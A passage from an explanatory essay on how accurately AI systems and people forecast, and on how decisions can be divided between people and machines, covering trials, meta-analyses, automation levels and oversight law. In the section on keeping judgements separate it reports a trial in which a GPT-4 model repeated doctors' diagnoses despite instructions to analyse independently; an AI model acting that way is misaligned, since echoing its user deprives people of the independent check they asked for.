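| Cassi | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models would have scored better by repeating the market price than they did with their own forecasts. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none demonstrably beat it, though Cassi and the superforecasters, alone among the entries, came close. Chance alone could have produced about two such results among so many entries, but others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

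Dominus's test is slightly harder than beating the price that forecasters saw, because it uses a newer, more accurate price. The price they saw was ten days old by the due date and had an average Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077 for the newer one. The human result also rests on only 57 market questions, so Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters means little.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on an old human baseline by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. In summer 2026 they led by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In another Metaculus contest, a bot was in first place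 on 20 August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. For now, the live contests are better evidence, and they suggest the best systems are about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions.

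Matching the best human forecasters still leaves a lot of error. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight recent models 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, and let them search only material published before then. The leading models matched the market on the questions that had a market price, but even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of forecasting 50% every time. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a 50% forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do worse than 50% on a quarter of questions if it always gave the likelier outcome a 75% chance.

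AI forecasts are also fast and cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes paying $8 for one that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Alexander also quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance leaves so little room for improvement. The near-tie of 2026 fits that view, but we would also expect a near-tie if AI were about to overtake people.

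### How accuracy falls with time

How fast accuracy falls depends mostly on how slowly the thing being forecast changes. Take a quantity that drifts around a long-run average, and suppose that a share *a* of any departure from the average remains a year later, plus random shocks. After *h* years only *a*^*h* of today's departure is left. The best possible forecast then has

R² = *a*^(2*h*),

even for someone who knows today's value exactly.

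| Share remaining after a year | R² after 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Forecasts of the last two quantities both look excellent after a year. After 25 years, forecasts of one are worthless, while forecasts of the other still account for about a third of the variation. The model assumes that *a* and the average never change, so it probably overstates how accurate real forecasts would be.

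How far ahead people can forecast reliably depends on the subject. Economists fail to predict most recessions even a year ahead, while demographers can forecast population decades ahead because most of the people concerned are already alive. Tetlock has written that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Open Philanthropy found a smaller drop in the published scores than this suggests. Accuracy was already low at one or two years, so it could not fall much further.

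### Forecasts over ten years or more

Open Philanthropy learned little from old long-range forecasts, even though they should make it possible to check all this. Many are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others are precise but lack a probability or a baseline, so a correct one may simply have been easy. The scoring can also go wrong. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy marked a 1975 forecast about space antennas in 1985 as 13 years off, because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

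Tetlock's project provides better evidence. In 1988 and 1997 his team asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 it also asked about changes to borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts with the same ranking measure as the tests of the Epic sepsis model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

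| Forecast | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On average, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a more than 70% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. The other forecasters gave them just over 50%. The specialists' worst false alarm was Iran, at 52%. Specialists had no such advantage on borders, perhaps because every border dispute has its own causes, whereas any country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb.

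These results disprove the claim that nobody can predict anything in world politics 25 years ahead, but they can't show much more. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and two of them, India and Pakistan, tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. They also point out that if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have vanished.

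### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent AI forecasts show that good forecasters can fail when change speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

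Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI doing so that year at 5%, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

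Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The misses on revenue and test scores are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones, because they all depend on the pace of one technology. For the same reason, the success of the company leaders is weak evidence of skill. They have inside information, but they also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate in a period when it happens.

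*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two rounds of a large survey, one year apart. Plans based on the first forecast would already need revising.

### From short-range scores to long-range judgement

Forecasters with excellent one-year scores probably carry some of their skill over to questions about the next fifty years. Starting from past frequencies, avoiding overconfidence and revising their views help them at any range. Superforecasters also maintained their accuracy on forecasts from four months to a year ahead.

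But as the simple model shows, we can't tell from one-year scores how quickly accuracy will fall after that. The scores also come mostly from questions where careful general reasoning is enough. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead over other forecasters grew with time, and on AI the experts did better than the superforecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) likewise calls excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Nobody gets enough feedback on 50-year forecasts to learn from them, so these forecasts don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting experience.

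Agreement between forecasters can't replace that feedback. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. All three may be right, but they could also share a mistake, since they rely on much the same research. The same AI systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, did not accept these figures and admitted that rejecting them looked bad. Both reactions are understandable, because neither system has a record on such questions.

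A good short-range record is therefore a reason to prefer a forecaster to one with no record, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate enough to justify an irreversible decision.

Choosing between options also requires forecasting what each would lead to, which is harder than forecasting events. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. Suppose a bad economy leads voters to vote out the government, and the economy stays bad for another year. A forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy if the opposition wins, even though the opposition would not be the cause.

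The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe the effect that forecasters were asked to predict. This should show whether AI systems can distinguish the causes of an outcome from mere signs of it. It will remain uncertain whether they can do so in real politics, where researchers cannot replay events. Forecasts of the results of randomised trials provide some evidence, but mostly about small programmes.

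### Responding to a nuclear warning

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He was right, and sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning. But his success is weak evidence that such judgement is reliable, because an officer who dismissed every warning without examining it would also have been right.

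A calculation with invented numbers shows which parts of the decision can be tested. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, the system would give about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would mean about a 50% chance.

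A second system with the same error rate would help if its false alarms were independent of the first system's. Both would then go off by mistake on the same day only once in a million days, so even in quiet times a double alarm would mean about a 91% chance of attack. If both systems react to the same sunlight or share faulty software, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays near 1%.

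Engineers can measure false alarms in daily use, test detection on practice launches and look for common causes, as they do for aircraft. These tests support trust in the equipment, but the answer depends heavily on how likely an attack is during a particular crisis, and no record can show that.

Forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 5%, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Someone who had trusted them equally should then give the first forecaster

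0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

of their trust. Twenty years of waiting would barely separate the two, although one risk is five times the other. With 100 independent questions of this kind, the forecasters would expect one event and five events, and the results would usually show who was closer.

A country can instead make the decision depend less on the forecast. If its missile submarines would survive a first strike, its leaders don't have to decide within minutes whether a warning is real. They can wait to see whether any warheads explode, so a false alarm does very little harm.

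### Keeping options open

The same reasoning appears in advice about the long-term future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible AI futures without relying on one date. They also advise governments to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research.

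Waiting is valuable only if it brings useful information. Imagine an irreversible step that has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. Taking it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

on average. Suppose that waiting costs *c*, and that there is a chance *q* of learning in time whether the step is good or bad. With that knowledge, people would take only good steps, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average. Without it, they would be back at 40. Waiting is therefore worth

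90*q* + 40(1 − *q*) − *c* = 40 + 50*q* − *c*.

Waiting is the better choice only if *c*, the loss from delay, is less than 50*q*. That limit is 25 if the chance of learning the truth is 50%, but only 1 if the chance is 2%.

For a civilisation's long-term course, *q* may be small. More research can show whether a technology is safe, but it may never settle which kind of society is best in a thousand years. The cost of delay can also be high, because risks add up. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

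1 − 0.99^*T*,

which is 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. A delay that leaves a danger in place can therefore close off more options than it protects.

Preventing everyone else from taking an irreversible step may also require an authority so powerful that nobody could later remove it. The case for keeping options open is strongest when delay would do little harm, further research is likely to be informative and no such authority is needed. For example, a law that expires after five years unless parliament renews it forces a new decision once some of the results are known.

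## Dividing a decision between a person and a machine

A person and a machine can share a decision in several ways. The machine can advise and leave the choice to a person, as a diagnostic model does. It can act unless someone stops it, as an autopilot does. Or it can settle the routine cases and refer the rest to a person, as Vara's screening software does with mammograms. In experiments, the pair has usually done worse than the better of the two working alone.

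### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked the ways of sharing a decision on a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed it into a guide for designers. In simplified form, the levels are:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
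| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores people |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the person is distracted, because the machine waits for approval at level 5 but goes ahead without it at level 6.

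Parasuraman and colleagues also split a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A weather service automates most of the first two, but a mayor still decides whether to evacuate a town. The F-16's ground-collision system automates all four. When a machine refers some cases to a person, as Vara's software does, the level also varies from case to case.

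NASA slides summarizing research on these choices report that more automation brings greater benefits when it works but causes greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of what is happening.

### Whether pairing helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, machines and human-machine pairs did the same task. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone.

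The result depended on who that was. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both partners, by 0.46 SD over the person. When the machine was better, the pair did 0.54 SD worse than the machine. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

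In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person saw the machine's answer and then made the final choice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

The hotel reviews show how hard that judgement is for the weaker partner. If the person and the machine make their mistakes independently, then out of 100 reviews

machine right, person wrong: 100 × 0.73 × 0.45 = 33
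person right, machine wrong: 100 × 0.55 × 0.27 = 15.

The person and the machine disagree on 48 reviews, and the machine is right about 69% of those. A person who always deferred to the machine would score 73%. The pair actually scored 69%, which implies that people picked the right answer in only about 60% of the disagreements. If the machine were right 99% of the time and the person 80%, the machine would be right in 96% of their disagreements, so the person should almost never overrule it.

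These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 newer papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. Person-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (SD). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs performed 0.35 SD worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some figures may be wrong.

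Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so dividing the work is promising but not yet proven.

### Trials with doctors

Early evidence from medicine was discouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, each worked through up to six written cases. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to it scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

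Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a follow-up with 70 physicians, using the same cases and scoring (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). They replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that had instructions for working with a doctor. It compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Doctors who saw the model's answer before forming their own scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted the model scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its answer.

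The new instructions probably helped, but the trial didn't compare them directly with the ordinary chatbot, and its doctors had more experience with AI than those in the earlier study. The model alone averaged 87%, so there was still no sign that the doctors improved on it. A second opinion from the model raised the doctor's score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and a stronger model would leave doctors less room to improve its answers.

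In a 2026 rheumatology trial, a language model made doctors faster but not more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases, and half of the physicians had help from Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in Europe. Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33% of cases with the model and 35% without it. They took an average of 94 seconds per case with the model and 206 seconds without it.

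The model alone was also right 33% of the time, so the doctors had little accuracy to gain from it. It was still useful because it cut the time they took by more than half. But the doctors who used the model were 57% confident on average, far above their accuracy, and the researchers saw signs that they relied on it too much. This is dangerous because a doctor who feels sure after 94 seconds may not order the test that would reveal a mistake.

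### Keeping the two judgements separate

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the model answered first, and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers. The model was repeating the doctor's diagnoses, even though its instructions called for an independent analysis.

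One remedy is to collect both judgements separately and let a formula combine them. Then even the weaker forecaster can help. Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors, with mean squared errors of 4 and 9. A weighted average that gives the better one 9/13 of the weight has a mean squared error of

(9/13)² × 4 + (4/13)² × 9 = 2.8,

which is lower than either forecaster's alone. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found a smaller gain of this kind on 4,974 forecasting questions. The best language model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, which came mainly from markets and crowds. Adding several models' forecasts by formula still cut the error of the existing forecasts by about 3%. When the models saw the existing forecast first, the value of combining fell by about half.

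For yes-or-no decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure. A person and a machine decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right with probability *p*, the machine with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = *pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*m*.

With *p* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.9, the procedure would be right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for either the machine alone or a majority vote of three people. The procedure needs 1.26 people per decision on average, and the vote needs 2.32 if the third person votes only to break a tie.

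The final answer differs from the machine's only when both people contradict it. They are then more likely to be right than the machine only if

*m*/(1 − *m*) < [*p*/(1 − *p*)]².

For *p* = 0.8 the right-hand side is 16, so the two people stop adding accuracy once the machine is right more than 94% of the time.

Real errors aren't independent, which lowers that limit. Berger and colleagues tried the procedure on six sets of past judgements, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. It was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than three-person votes and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was even more accurate on all six sets, partly because people and machines tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

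### Why supervision weakens as machines improve

These experiments tested people who were paying attention. A supervisor who rarely finds anything wrong is in a worse position. Someone who checks 50 decisions each working day from a machine that errs once in 1,000 will meet an error about once a month. If the machine improves to one error in 100,000, they will meet one about every nine years.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses factories and power plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking the machine's reasoning is no easier. The operator is expected to judge whether the machine is right, yet the owners installed it because it makes the decision better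 or faster than the operator does.

Taking over from the machine is harder still. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that people running a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and usually something has already gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual.

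The crew of Air France 447 faced this kind of handover. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and moved the sidestick from side to side almost to its limits, much like the overcorrecting operator that Bainbridge describes. He overcorrected partly because the aircraft responded more sharply to sideways movements of the stick after the computers switched to alternate law. The other co-pilot asked several times for a descent and called the captain, but the aircraft had left its safe flight envelope within a minute, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain arrived after the stall had begun and had to make sense of it without having seen how it started.

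Some recent evidence suggests that doctors can lose skill after they start working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI.

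A loss of that size could cancel the benefit of the AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports that in 17,604 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without it. That is a gain of 2.2 points, against a loss of 6 in the Polish clinics. If both figures held in one hospital, it would come out behind once doctors worked without the AI in more than about 27% of examinations:

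2.2 × 0.73 ≈ 6 × 0.27.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on the real system or in a simulator, and automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. She observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever practise on the job. Any comparison between a supervised machine and an unsupervised one should include the cost of that training.

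### Dhar's test

Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, proposed assigning decisions to people or machines according to risk, judged by how predictable the outcome is and how serious a mistake would be. A machine can take over decisions that are predictable and whose mistakes are minor, such as filtering spam. The more serious a mistake would be, the more predictable the decision must be before a machine takes it over.

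A simple calculation shows why. If an organisation can accept an average loss of *L* per decision and each error costs *C*, the machine's accuracy has to be at least

1 − *L*/*C*.

When *L* is €1, a decision needs 90% accuracy if an error costs €10 and 99.9% if an error costs €1,000. For the same reason, aviation rules allow minor failures far more often than catastrophic ones.

The test is a good first filter, but it doesn't consider how well a person would do. People also make more errors when outcomes are hard to predict. If a machine gets a high-stakes decision wrong 10% of the time and people get it wrong 20% of the time, the machine should make it, unless there is another reason not to use the machine. The test also treats all decisions of one type alike, although a machine may be reliable on most cases and poor on a few.

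### What a review is worth

Referral takes advantage of that difference between cases. Suppose an office has 10,000 claims to decide, and its software marks 9,000 as routine and 1,000 as uncertain. The error rates are invented:

| | Routine claims | Uncertain claims | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4% | 12% | 480 |
| Machine | 1% | 20% | 290 |
| Machine decides routine claims, person decides uncertain ones | 1% | 12% | 210 |

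An official's time costs €20 per claim, and the machine's running cost is negligible. The total cost then depends on what an error costs:

| Cost of one error | Person alone | Machine alone | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €248,000 | €29,000 | €41,000 |
| €1,000 | €680,000 | €290,000 | €230,000 |
| €10,000 | €5,000,000 | €2,900,000 | €2,120,000 |

Referral saves 80 errors for €20,000 of officials' time, so it beats the machine alone once an error costs more than €250. In general, a case is worth referring if

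(machine's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of review.

Referring uncertain cases to a person therefore helps only if the person is better at them than the machine, and many cases that are hard for a machine are also hard for people. Officials who no longer see any routine claims could also lose practice, and their error rate on uncertain claims could rise from 12% to 18%. If each error costs €1,000, referral would then no longer save money.

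Having officials check the routine claims too is much less attractive. The machine makes 90 errors among them. If the officials caught half, each error they caught would cost €4,000 in review time:

9,000 × €20 ÷ 45 = €4,000.

They would achieve even this gain only if they never reversed a correct decision. If they wrongly reversed just 0.5% of the 8,910 correct ones, they would add about 45 new errors and cancel the gain. Checking a small random sample takes less work and still shows whether the machine's error rate has changed.

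### Reasons other than accuracy

Someone still has to choose the goal, which in breast screening includes deciding how to weigh missed cancers against radiologists' time. People can disagree about that even when they agree on every forecast.

A patient has the right to refuse an operation that would probably lengthen their life, however accurate the forecast is. Patients can also consent to let a machine decide, as people with diabetes do when they start using automated insulin delivery.

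When a decision harms someone, a person or institution has to answer for it, pay compensation and fix the cause. A machine can't lose its licence or be sued. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), regulation and liability in medicine still assume that a human supervises the AI. The experience of Robodebt's victims showed that people also need to be able to appeal to someone with the authority to depart from the rule.

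None of these reasons requires a person to approve every decision. A doctor sets the blood sugar target once, and the pump then makes hundreds of adjustments a day. An appeals officer sees only the contested cases. An institution can accept liability for a system without reviewing each of its outputs.

Many people want more control than this. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked American online workers how much AI help they would like with 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to medical diagnosis. The most popular answer was that a person should lead and the AI assist. On average, full automation wasn't the preferred choice for any task. Willingness to delegate was most closely associated with trusting the machine's ability and believing that it shared the person's values. Each task had only about five answers per version of the survey, and opinions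 about particular tasks may well have changed, since the survey predates today's chatbots.

### Oversight in law and in war

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

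The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

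Military commitments are vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

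"Involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike (level 5), one who has ten seconds to object (level 6), or one who switches on a system that picks its own targets (level 7 or above). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Checks in name only

Critics of human oversight reply that a person who has little influence over a decision may only serve to take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the company that built or bought the system. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which public discussion dwelt more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had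 left them unprepared.

The objection is strong where the reviewer has only seconds per case, sees only the machine's conclusion, or needs a manager's permission to disagree. The reviewer's signature then makes the process look safer than it is and can also remove legal protection. European data protection law gives people rights against some decisions made solely by automated means, so an organisation might try to avoid the law by adding a clerk who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this tactic by ruling that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

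But the objection applies to empty checks, and an organisation can find out whether its own are empty. A low rate of overruling proves little, because the machine may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the cases. A better test is to plant cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures can make operators distrust a machine, so the organisation should tell reviewers straight afterwards which cases were tests. If they miss most of the planted errors, the organisation should give them more time and authority, or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard and accept responsibility for the machine's decisions itself.
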